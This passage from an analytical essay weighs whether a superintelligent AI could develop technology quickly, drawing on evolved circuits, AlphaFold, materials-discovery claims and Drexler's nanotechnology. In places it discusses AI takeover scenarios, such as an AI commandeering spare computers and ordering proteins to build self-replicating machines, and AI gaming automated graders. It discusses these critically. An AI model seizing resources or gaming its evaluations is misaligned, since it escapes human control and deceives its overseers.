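On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, rests on sound foundations. A committee of five physicists kept the proof private while they checked it, then released it. The blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* complains that their checks mainly compared the Lean code with the written claims. It also disputes that the work solves half of the prize problem on Yang–Mills theory, and says it contains few of the new ideas that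 physicists need. Part of the dispute is whether the formal statement captures the question that physicists care about, which Lean can't check.

### Circuits and detectors

Designs for physical devices are more relevant to the argument. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex published an early example in 1996. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. He used a chip with connections that software can rearrange, and limited the circuit to 100 of the chip's logic cells, with no clock. A string of 1,800 bits set the connections, so there were about 10⁵⁴² possible circuits.

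Thompson started with 50 random circuits. A program loaded each one onto the real chip, played both tones and measured how differently the circuit responded to each. It then combined and mutated the best circuits to make the next generation. After a few thousand generations he had one that worked. The circuit was somehow distinguishing signals that last about 100,000 times as long as the few nanoseconds each cell takes to react.

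Only about a third of the cells mattered. A few of those had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. They must have influenced the rest through some physical effect that digital designers normally try to exclude, such as interference between neighbouring components. Thompson and Paul Layzell later explained part of how the circuit worked.

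The circuit was surprising but impractical. It did worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, and it was reliable only over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved. An ordinary engineer allowed to use a clock could easily build a circuit for the same job that would work on any such chip. Thompson's circuit used remarkably few parts because the checker rewarded telling the tones apart on one chip in one room and gave no credit for reliability elsewhere.

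In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (*Physical Review X*, 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a simulator to check detector designs. Gravitational-wave detectors use lasers and mirrors to measure tiny stretches of space caused by events such as colliding black holes. The researchers described a large arrangement of optical parts whose settings could be adjusted to produce familiar detectors and a vast number of unfamiliar ones. A program started from many different settings and adjusted them to increase the simulated sensitivity.

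"Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors" presents 50 designs, found by computer search, that did better in simulation than the best human plans for a next-generation gravitational-wave detector. The best of them could observe up to 50 times the volume of space, which means seeing at most about 3.7 times as far, because volume grows with the cube of distance. Nobody has built one, and a real detector might have sources of noise that the simulator leaves out.

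People now understand at least part of what the program found. *Quanta Magazine* reported in 2025 that Adhikari's team spent months working out why one design included an extra ring of light several kilometres long. The ring reduced quantum noise using a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

A group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton went from simulation to working hardware. Their 2024 paper in *Nature Communications* is about the metal structures that guide high-frequency radio signals on a chip. Engineers normally start from a few regular shapes and adjust their dimensions. Sengupta's group instead divided the area into small squares, each with or without metal. Even a 16×16 grid allows about 10⁷⁷ patterns. They trained a neural network to predict a pattern's behavior much faster than a full electromagnetic simulation could,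 and a search program used those predictions to find good patterns.

The resulting shapes look almost random. Sengupta said that people cannot really understand the shapes, although they can work better than conventional designs. The group had some of the circuits made and measured them, so these results don't depend on a simulator alone. The method also cut the design time to minutes, but Sengupta warned that the program sometimes produces arrangements that don't work, which human designers still have to catch. People understand the physics of these structures completely, but they don't have a short explanation of why a particular pattern does well, and such an explanation may not exist.

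### Disputed credit and rejected research

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had helped discover a novel enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If Claude drew on those findings, the case shows little about what a machine can find on its own. In a similar dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem, *Information Age* reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on it, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and spent some $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies this, and checking that an answer is correct does not show where the idea came from.

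Machines also do worse when the goal is vague. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, including writing the code and running the experiments, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and those researchers may have favoured their own approach.

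### How selection affects the evidence

In nearly all of these cases, people chose both the goal and the method of checking results, and they usually chose goals that a computer could check quickly. Thompson's search needed roughly 5,000 generations of 50 circuits, or 250,000 tests. At about five seconds each, the tests took two weeks. If each test had taken a day, the search would have taken almost 700 years.

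Choosing goals is a large part of finding a route. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas" is often much harder than proving them. Astra was given its conjectures, though it had to find some intermediate steps itself. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions its newer model answered, and suspected that the model had posed them. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked.

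The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom cite, complains that "successes are announced and failures are not". The few known success rates vary widely. AlphaEvolve improved on 14 of 54 matrix sizes, or 26 per cent. A Google DeepMind proof-searching agent resolved nine of 353 formal statements based on Erdős problems, or 2.5 per cent. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results, or about 9 per cent. Its true success rate may be higher, because it published only what it judged significant and some groups may answer several problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that its model failed to solve.

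Open problems are also a biased test, because people have failed to solve all of them, so they can't show where people do better than machines. In a project called First Proof, mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had already solved without publishing the proofs, and the organisers gave them to four AI systems. Referees accepted at least one answer to seven of the problems, but none of the systems produced an acceptable proof for the other three. People and machines seem to miss different things, so a machine can find what we overlooked without being better at mathematics overall.

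Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms are of this kind. Thompson's program had no concept of a tone or a transistor, and it found a strange circuit because it tried arrangements that engineers avoid for good reasons. Such cases support the claim that human designers overlook workable designs. They also make the third premise easier to accept, because a smarter mind could run the same kind of search and would probably be better at choosing where to look.

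But people can run these searches too. Once a computer has produced a detector design, engineers can describe that route, even if they don't fully understand it. So human designers with search programs are harder to outdo than the engineers of 1996 were.

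## How much experiment a smarter mind would still need

Thompson's search for a tone detector took only two weeks because he could test a circuit in five seconds. Most technologies take much longer to test. Premise 4 is that a smarter mind could test and build its routes at an acceptable cost. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked this idea in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems.

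Kelly was answering a scenario in which a new superintelligence takes over the internet's spare computers and works out within hours how artificial proteins fold. It orders some proteins from laboratories by email, and two days later they arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced ones. Kelly replied that nobody could discover how cells age by reading everything ever written about them and thinking hard, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Collecting the data takes calendar time, since a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. (The governing council of CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beam went round it in 2008.)

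A computer model of a cell could run faster than the cell, but Kelly points out that somebody would have to check the model against real cells. He accepts that a superintelligence would speed up science and denies only that the results would be instant. His essay is therefore compatible with a mind that does fifty years of research in five, which would be enough to upset most forecasts. In a shorter restatement, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that persistence and imagination often succeed where the smartest people fail. This objection is weaker here, because a mind that outperforms experts at research must have whatever persistence and imagination research requires.

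### What a few pictures contain

In the same year, Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite position in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star per second, and people record the changes as bits. After about seven weeks they have a grid of 4,194,304 bits, and the next grid comes ten years later. Researchers work out that the grids are pictures of a world with five dimensions of space, and they derive most of its physics from the first few frames. Much later, their descendants get into the senders' computer network and order protein-like molecules that build nanomachines. The time from the first real conversation to the nanomachines is three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people on Earth.

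Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not its leading one, by the third frame of a falling apple. One bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but twenty bits are enough in principle to pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones. An ordinary photograph contains millions of bits, and the equations of general relativity are short.

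That comparison assumes that the bits are relevant to the question. titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, argued in 2023 that nearly all of them aren't. The first few frames would reveal a lot, such as that objects exist and can accelerate, but frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. Apples are also poor subjects for discovering Newton's law that masses attract each other. Two apples that fall side by side don't visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against the law. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, their attraction moves each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that, apparently because of a slip in dividing the force by the mass.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in 1798, he needed lead balls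 of about 160 kilograms and an apparatus shielded from draughts.

Evidence for general relativity is even harder to get. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers needed very long records to notice the difference. titotal also asked readers to study pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without any law of gravitation. A mind that deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

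titotal reads the claim more strictly than Yudkowsky worded it. A mind that listed every simple set of physical laws might well include general relativity after three frames, or after none. But a builder has to know which law on the list is true.

A real AI could look up the known laws of physics. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, another reply to the story, argues that a mind can skip steps only by reusing knowledge that came from somewhere else. *Think Twice*, a response to Kelly, cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, which takes about 168 bits to store. It treats this as a sign that science might need less data than we think. But the participants were reusing knowledge, since they already knew what Napoleon looked like, and nobody could identify a stranger from 42 pixels. A smarter mind would start with all of published science,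 so it might learn a lot from one new measurement in a well-studied field, and much less in a field where people have hardly measured anything.

### Calculating instead of testing

Even a mind that knew the right laws would still have to work out what they imply, as computational physicists like titotal do. Physicists have had the basic equation for electrons in ordinary materials since 1926, but it is hard to solve because the exact state of a group of electrons depends on all their positions at once. If we allow only ten positions along each of the three dimensions, describing one electron takes 10³ numbers and describing N of them takes 10³ᴺ. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Describing their exact state would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

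Physicists therefore approximate. The most popular method, density functional theory, calculates the overall density of the electrons instead of tracking every combination of their positions. Its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a material with ten times as many takes a thousand times as long. The simplest version is inaccurate for some properties that engineers need, such as the band gap of silicon, which it puts at about half the measured value. A band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have, and it determines the colour of an LED. A method called GW usually comes much closer to the measured value, but its computing time grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of electrons. If GW takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it takes almost two years for 1,000.

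A smarter mind might find better approximations, as people have done many times, or use a quantum computer for some of these problems. It would still have to measure a piece of silicon to learn which impurities are in it. But even a rough calculation can save a lot of laboratory work. If it correctly rules out 90 per cent of the candidate materials, only a tenth are left to make and test.

### What faster thinking gains

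Suppose a project takes ten years, nine of thought and one of experiment. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the thinking in a little over three days. The whole project then takes about 1.01 years, a gain of 9.9 times. In general, if experiments take up a fraction e of the original time, thought becomes s times faster, and a new route needs a fraction r of the original experiments, then

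gain = 1 / ((1 − e)/s + re)

| Time spent on experiments | Experiments still needed | Gain if thought is 1,000 times faster | Gain if thought is 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| one tenth | all | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| one tenth | a tenth | 92 | 100 |
| half | all | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| half | a tenth | 19.8 | 20.0 |

Kelly is right that faster thinking soon stops helping much. In the first row, another thousandfold increase in speed raises the gain only from 9.9 to 10.0, while dropping one experiment in ten would raise it to 11. The dispute is therefore about whether intelligence changes which experiments are needed. If it does, a fast mind has a strong reason to leave the human route. Following that route more quickly might gain it a factor of two, while a route with fewer tests might gain it a factor of twenty.

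In some projects nearly all the time goes to testing. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genome being published, and US regulators authorised it in December. A mind that designed the same vaccine in one second would have saved a few days out of eleven months. Moderna could design it so quickly because researchers had already done much of the thinking and experimenting during years of work on related coronaviruses.

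The formula also leaves out how the experiments depend on each other. A thousand unrelated two-week tests would take 38 years on one laboratory bench, or two weeks on a thousand benches. But if each test depends on the result of the one before, twenty of them take forty weeks, no matter how many benches there are. A mind that wanted results quickly would look for routes with few rounds of testing, even if each round were enormous.

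### Six ways to save experiments

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that experiments would slow down a fast mind. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare this limit to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, because the hour in the shop stays the same. They then list six ways a smart enough mind could need fewer tests or run faster ones. Each works in some cases and has a drawback.

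The first is to find the answer in existing observations. General relativity explained Mercury's orbit before anyone tested the theory at the 1919 eclipse, so a careful thinker could have accepted it without waiting. If Anyone Builds It puts the wait at eight years, but Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. Eight years is about right counting from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction of how far the sun bends starlight. That prediction was half the correct value, and he corrected it by reasoning before any astronomer had managed to test it. Thought replaced an experiment here, but only because generations of astronomers had tracked Mercury for other reasons, and in most fields nobody has happened to collect the right data.

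The second way is to find a quicker test that is just as reliable. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. A heart recording shows quickly whether a drug suppresses them. When an American trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. Doctors had relied on the quick test, and they needed the slower trial to learn that a drug could suppress irregular heartbeats and still increase deaths.

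A smarter mind could also run many rough tests in parallel and combine the results. If each test is typically off by 10 points at random, the average of 100 tests is typically off by only 1. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the tests share, so if every result is 5 points too high, the average will be too. Running more tests also doesn't help if they are the wrong kind, such as experiments on mice to study an effect that occurs only in people.

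Fourth, a mind could test many changes at once and work out the effect of each by reasoning. Seven yes-or-no changes to a design allow 128 combinations, and statisticians can estimate the separate effect of each change from only eight of them. But each estimate also includes the interactions within three pairs of changes, and no analysis of the eight results can separate these from the effect of the single change, because either could produce the same numbers. The method works well when the changes act independently. It is least reliable for designs whose parts are useless alone and excellent together, where a smarter mind is supposed to have its greatest advantage over local search.

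The fifth suggestion is to build faster equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a bacterium that makes all the drugs a mind wants to test, or one controlled by radio signals. Somebody would first have to develop either bacterium in experiments that run at ordinary speed. If a new tool takes a year to build and cuts a seven-day test to one day, it saves more time than it took to build only after 61 tests.

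They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule because researchers kept improving their methods. That saved 13 per cent of the planned time, but the 2003 sequence still lacked about 8 per cent of the genome, which researchers didn't finish filling in until 2022. Methods kept improving after the project ended, and the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 two decades later. Better tools can make a huge difference, but in this case most of the benefit went to later projects.

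Finally, a mind could skip the test and build something that works whichever of its guesses is right. NTS-2, a GPS test satellite launched in 1977, carried a correction for Einstein's theory that engineers could switch on. They left it off for about twenty days, saw the clock run fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and then turned it on. (Yudkowsky and Soares say instead that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that used the theory and one that didn't.) Building for every possibility was easy here because there were only two. Ten open yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 combinations, and a device that can handle all of them may be impossible to build. Such a device may also fail if the truth is something nobody guessed.

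Engineers already replace tests with thought when tests are expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that programmers test software constantly, while the builders of a space probe spend years getting it right before launch. But the builders also avoid surprises by choosing parts that have flown before. A mind that wanted to skip experiments would have the same reason to prefer familiar materials and well-understood physics, because more unusual routes have less existing data to replace the tests. This would keep it closer to routes that people can describe.

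### The experiments behind AlphaFold

Part of the scenario that Kelly mocked has since come true. In November 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in an international competition about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. Those methods can take months or years for one protein. Andrei Lupas, a biologist in Germany who helped assess the competition, had spent ten years trying to determine the structure of one protein from X-ray data. With AlphaFold's prediction as a guide, his group determined it from the same data in about half an hour.

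AlphaFold learned to predict these shapes from experimental data rather than deriving them from the laws of physics. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, an archive that scientists had been filling since 1971 and that held about 170,000 structures by then. The archive's managers estimate that replacing its contents would cost around $20 billion. AlphaFold also compares related proteins from many species, using variants that had survived natural selection and that biologists had sequenced. If two positions in a protein tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded shape.

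By 2022 DeepMind had released more than 200 million predicted protein structures, over a thousand for every structure in the archive when AlphaFold 2 appeared. The predictions save an enormous amount of experimental work, but they came after fifty years of experiments. In 2023 Tom Terwilliger and colleagues compared some of them directly with X-ray data. Many matched very well, but others differed substantially even though AlphaFold had rated them as very reliable. The team advised biologists to treat the predictions as useful hypotheses. Scientists still add well over ten thousand measured structures to the archive every year.

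A newer version, AlphaFold 3 (2024), also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs. In 2025, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested it and similar programs on structures published after the programs' training data ended. The less a new case resembled the training data, the worse the predictions were. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, reported that its latest system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard set of unfamiliar cases. The company kept the details private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better method rather than more data.

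### Materials on paper and in the furnace

Materials science has no archive as well suited to the purpose, so researchers there have relied more on calculation. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which it considered the most stable. DeepMind used a neural network to propose crystals, checked them with density functional theory, and trained the network further on the results. A crystal counts as stable if the calculation predicts that it won't break down into other known compounds at absolute zero, but the calculation doesn't show how to make it.

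Materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined DeepMind's list of predicted crystals in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and some contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which would make them useless for most purposes. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which supports the claim that they are stable but doesn't show that the program led anyone to them.

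A paper published on the same day described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and took X-ray measurements, and software interpreted the measurements and chose the next recipe. The paper reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds of the 58 it attempted. In 2024 Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the measurements and concluded that none of the 41 was new. They argued that in most cases the computer had predicted a crystal with different metal atoms in a regular pattern, while the furnace had probably produced a known material with the same atoms mixed at random. The two can be hard to tell apart with the kind of X-ray measurement the A-Lab used. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, acknowledged that people could analyse the measurements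 better but maintained that the A-Lab had shown what an automated laboratory could do.

The robots had sped up the synthesis, which left the analysis as the weak point. A similar mistake seems to have happened in 2025, when Microsoft presented a material that its program MatterGen had designed and a laboratory had made. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the material was a disordered compound that had been known since 1972 and was in the program's training data.

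People who build these systems are now investing in experiments. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's leaders, helped found Periodic Labs in 2025 to run automated laboratories that produce experimental data for AI. That December, Google DeepMind announced plans to open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026. They apparently expect smarter programs to make laboratory work more valuable, at least for now.

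### How far ahead a mind can predict

A mind needs fewer experiments if it can predict their results. Neil Lawrence objects that errors in a long prediction accumulate until more computing power no longer helps, as in weather forecasting. If small errors in a forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by about twenty days, the time it takes errors to double ten times. Extending it by another twenty days would require measurements a million times more precise than the original ones.

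In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala replies that a limit on prediction doesn't imply that people are close to it. Human mental simulations tend to handle only about three causes and six steps, while ordinary computer models can have thousands of variables. He adds that chess experts win by responding well as the game develops, rather than by planning all of it from the first move. But a mind that relies on responding to events still has to wait for them to happen. Sotala grants that progress in physics would probably require new experiments, and suggests that an AI could concentrate on fields that need fewer, such as mathematics and software.

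An engineer can also choose designs that are easy to predict. Nobody can forecast the exact motion of the air in a room a month from now, but a thermostat will keep the temperature near 20 degrees because it corrects errors before they grow. A smarter mind could choose a route that relies on parts like that. It would have less choice when developing a medical treatment or a mass-market product, which at some point means working with living bodies or whole economies.

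### Estimates of the gain

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a given increase in intelligence would add. Economists ask the same about workers and machines. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and physical limits. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these over time.

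For biology, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that it could do a century's work in one year, because experiments and equipment have to go through a certain number of rounds that reasoning can't replace. He estimates a speedup of about ten times, so by the earlier formula the remaining experiments would take about a tenth of the original time.

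One of his reasons for optimism is that biologists could have made important discoveries much earlier. They knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. A smarter mind could have shortened that delay by doing the key experiments sooner, but it would still have needed to do them. In 2005 several groups compared sequences and noticed that pieces of CRISPR matched the DNA of viruses, which a better thinker might have found sooner. But it took an experiment on yoghurt bacteria in 2007 to confirm that the system protects against viruses, and laboratory work in 2011 to discover an essential piece of RNA.

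Amodei's stronger point is that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and small effects are hard to detect. If 10 per cent of untreated patients die, showing that a drug reduces this to 9 per cent takes about 13,500 patients in each group by the usual statistical standards, while showing a reduction to 5 per cent takes about 430. A mind that designed a much better drug would therefore need a much smaller trial to show that it worked. In this case a better design reduces the amount of experiment needed, as premise 4 requires. However, a larger benefit doesn't make rare side effects easier to find.

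Tom Reed (2026) is more pessimistic about AI that learns only inside data centres. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, he argues that automated AI research won't quickly produce an AI that is good at everything, because skill comes from practice and data centres lack the data for practising most tasks. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed notes that the human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a standard programming test. An AI that improved itself against such tests might mainly become better at passing them. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports that human skill also depends on feedback. Weather forecasters, who soon learn whether they were right, become skilled, while parole officers mostly don't.

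This fits the results of machine search so far, which has succeeded most clearly in games and mathematics, where answers can be checked quickly and reliably. But Reed's argument is weaker for technology than for business or politics. He thinks nobody can simulate a market because the preferences that drive it don't exist until people act on them. A furnace or a cell culture has no preferences, and a laboratory can test a new alloy without selling it to anyone. Reed's claim is also about isolated data centres. An AI that could direct even a modest laboratory would have some of the practice he considers essential.

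Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, for example, expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop things like molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI suggests choosing one technology, stating how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would need to develop it. It knows of only one public example of this approach, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robots and found that it could double in size within weeks.

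Such an estimate doesn't require anyone to imagine a superintelligence's ideas. If a billion AIs with the abilities of top human experts could develop a technology in three years, smarter ones could presumably do it at least as fast. A finding that the expert-level AIs would be slow is less informative. Suppose the best route people can describe needs thirty rounds of tests, each taking two weeks and depending on the results of the last. AIs that followed it would need at least sixty weeks, however fast they thought, but a smarter mind might know a route with only three rounds.

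## Molecular nanotechnology as a test of the argument

Molecular nanotechnology has probably come closest to getting the kind of detailed study that Epoch AI recommends. Physicists, chemists and engineers have argued for decades about whether it could work and which steps could lead to it. Nobody has built it, so it can't show whether a smarter mind would find a better route. But people have described several routes in detail and have had up to 45 years to try them.

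### Feynman's speck of dust

Feynman (1960), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, calculated how little space the world's books need. He put the total at 24 million volumes, or about 10¹⁵ bits, and allowed 100 atoms per bit in case some drifted. The resulting 10¹⁷ atoms would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch (about 0.13 millimetres) wide, roughly the size of the smallest speck of dust the eye can make out.

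This figure is a lower bound on capability. Someone has shown that it is attainable, and a better design may exceed it. Feynman knew the figure was attainable because DNA stores a bit in about 50 atoms. He was describing only what the laws of physics allow. When he did need a method, to read letters shrunk 25,000 times, he chose an existing one and said that people would "undoubtedly find a better way".

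If Anyone Builds It compares Feynman's speck with a two-terabyte memory card. It treats the card's storage element as a cube 0.6 millimetres wide, which would make the speck about 6,000 times denser. The true gap is larger, because two terabytes take up roughly 600 square millimetres of the densest flash memory of 2024. Even counting only the layer that holds the data, about a hundredth of a millimetre thick, the speck is some 200,000 times denser.

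Synthetic DNA has come much closer. In 2020 Lee Organick and colleagues recovered files from a sample with only about ten copies of each strand, a density of 17 exabytes per gram. That is about half of Feynman's density, though DNA is far slower to write and read than a memory card. In 2016 a group in Delft stored a kilobyte by moving chlorine atoms on a copper surface, and used it to write part of Feynman's lecture. Feynman's estimate has held up better than his method, since he had imagined dots of one metal beside dots of another.

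He was also tentative about how to make small machines. He suggested building mechanical hands at a quarter of normal size, then using them to build hands a quarter of that size, and so on. Six rounds would shrink things about 4,000 times, enough to make a car a millimetre long. He called this a long and difficult programme and asked his audience to think of a quicker one. Chipmakers did, by projecting patterns of light onto silicon. Another of his suggestions, evaporating one layer of material on top of another, is much closer to what chip factories do.

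Feynman also offered $1,000 for a motor less than a sixty-fourth of an inch on each side. The engineer William McLellan won the money in 1960 by building one with tweezers and a microscope, without the new technique Feynman had hoped for. A second prize, for shrinking a page of text 25,000 times, went unclaimed until 1985, according to The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003).

### What Nanosystems calculates

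Drexler turned this way of reasoning into a method called exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to show that a device is possible before anyone can build it. He modeled it on Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets and, in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, describes it as studying "the timeless implications of known physical law" instead of the consequences of what people decide to do.

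His fullest use of the method is the book *Nanosystems* (1992). *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024), an enthusiast's commentary, lists the book's main claims. Machines could position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, and each could carry out more than a million assembly operations a second. Working together, they could build a kilogram of product in under three hours. A computer built this way could perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second on one watt.

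Much of the book is about whether such machines would be accurate enough. Heat makes every part vibrate, and a part that something holds in place with stiffness k strays by a typical distance of

σ = √(k_B T / k)

where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. Along any one direction, the part would then be more than 0.1 nanometres out of place about once in a million tries. Doubling the stiffness reduces this to about four in a trillion. An arm with a hundredth of the stiffness would typically stray by 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of the bond, which is why Drexler preferred stiff materials such as diamond.

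Drexler also chose designs because they were easy to analyse, even when other designs might perform better. His computers use sliding diamond rods because in 1992 he could calculate how rods behave more reliably than how electronic parts of that size would. If such a clumsy computer would work, a good one should do better. In 1996, he and Ralph Merkle analysed a less clumsy design and estimated that it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation, though they made less cautious assumptions. His 1992 book also sketches a robotic arm of about four million atoms. According to If Anyone Builds It, a later atom-by-atom design for a similar machine needed 2,596 atoms.

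In 1998 Robert Freitas applied the method to medicine and designed an artificial red blood cell on paper. It is a diamond or corundum pressure tank a thousandth of a millimetre wide. He calculated that the tank could withstand 100,000 atmospheres but set its design pressure at only 1,000. Even at that pressure, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells.

Safety margins like these protect against wrong numbers but are less useful against effects the designer left out, and Freitas's hundredfold margin doesn't help if nobody can make the tank. Yudkowsky, who finds the case for nanofactories persuasive, conceded in *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?* that the case rests on abstract reasoning and that such reasoning sometimes goes wrong. Nobody had calculated the behaviour of a whole nanofactory atom by atom.

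*Nanosystems* has much less to offer on how to get there. One chapter discusses possible paths, but Drexler doesn't work them out in the same detail as the machines. At a US Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked him what to expect by 2010. Drexler answered that he knew how to calculate the behaviour of molecular machinery but not the rate of progress of a research programme. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter from a popular book he co-wrote, similarly says that people can foresee some of the results but not the "precise path and timetable". (Drexler co-founded the institute to prepare people for such technologies.)

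### Two routes from present tools

Living cells prove that some molecular machines work. The protein kinesin carries cargo along fibres inside the cell, taking up to 200 steps a second. Ribosomes read genetic instructions and assemble proteins to match. These machines are soft and work in warm water, so they don't prove that stiff diamond machines would work in a vacuum.

In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) proposed starting from the cell's machinery. Engineers would design new proteins, have bacteria make them, and let them assemble themselves in water. The more than 50 proteins of a ribosome can do this even in a test tube. The resulting machines would hold molecules in position while the molecules react. These machines would then build a second generation from stronger materials, and that generation could work without water and at extreme temperatures.

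In 1981, Drexler argued that designing new proteins was easier than predicting the shapes of natural ones. Nobody could then predict a natural protein's shape from its sequence, which seemed to rule out design. He reasoned that a scientist wants to predict how every natural protein folds, while an engineer can choose just the sequences that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folds predictably, about 10⁶⁰⁰ are usable.

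Drexler added that engineers could accomplish each step "in many ways". They could switch to another chain molecule that folds more predictably if proteins proved too hard to design. His first paper on the subject therefore already relied on routes he hadn't worked out.

Freitas and Merkle prefer to skip the soft machines and build the first stiff parts directly, using a microscope with an extremely fine tip to place reactive molecules on a diamond surface. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the goal as a factory that might fit on a desk and turn simple feedstocks such as natural gas or acetylene into diamond-like products. Open Philanthropy reports that Drexler considers "atom by atom", a phrase often used for this kind of building, technically inaccurate. His machines would move small reactive molecules, and the atoms would rearrange as the molecules react.

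The direct route is far too slow unless the first machines can make more machines. A milligram of diamond contains about 5 × 10¹⁹ atoms. A single tip placing one atom a second would need 1.6 trillion years to place them all, and at Drexler's rate of a million a second it would need 1.6 million years. Building a kilogram in 10,000 seconds at the faster rate would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. If their number doubled every 10,000 seconds, as *Nanosystems* suggests a factory's equipment could, one device would grow into that many in about six days. Nearly all the uncertainty about timing is therefore about how long it would take to build the first device.

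### The route Yudkowsky couldn't name

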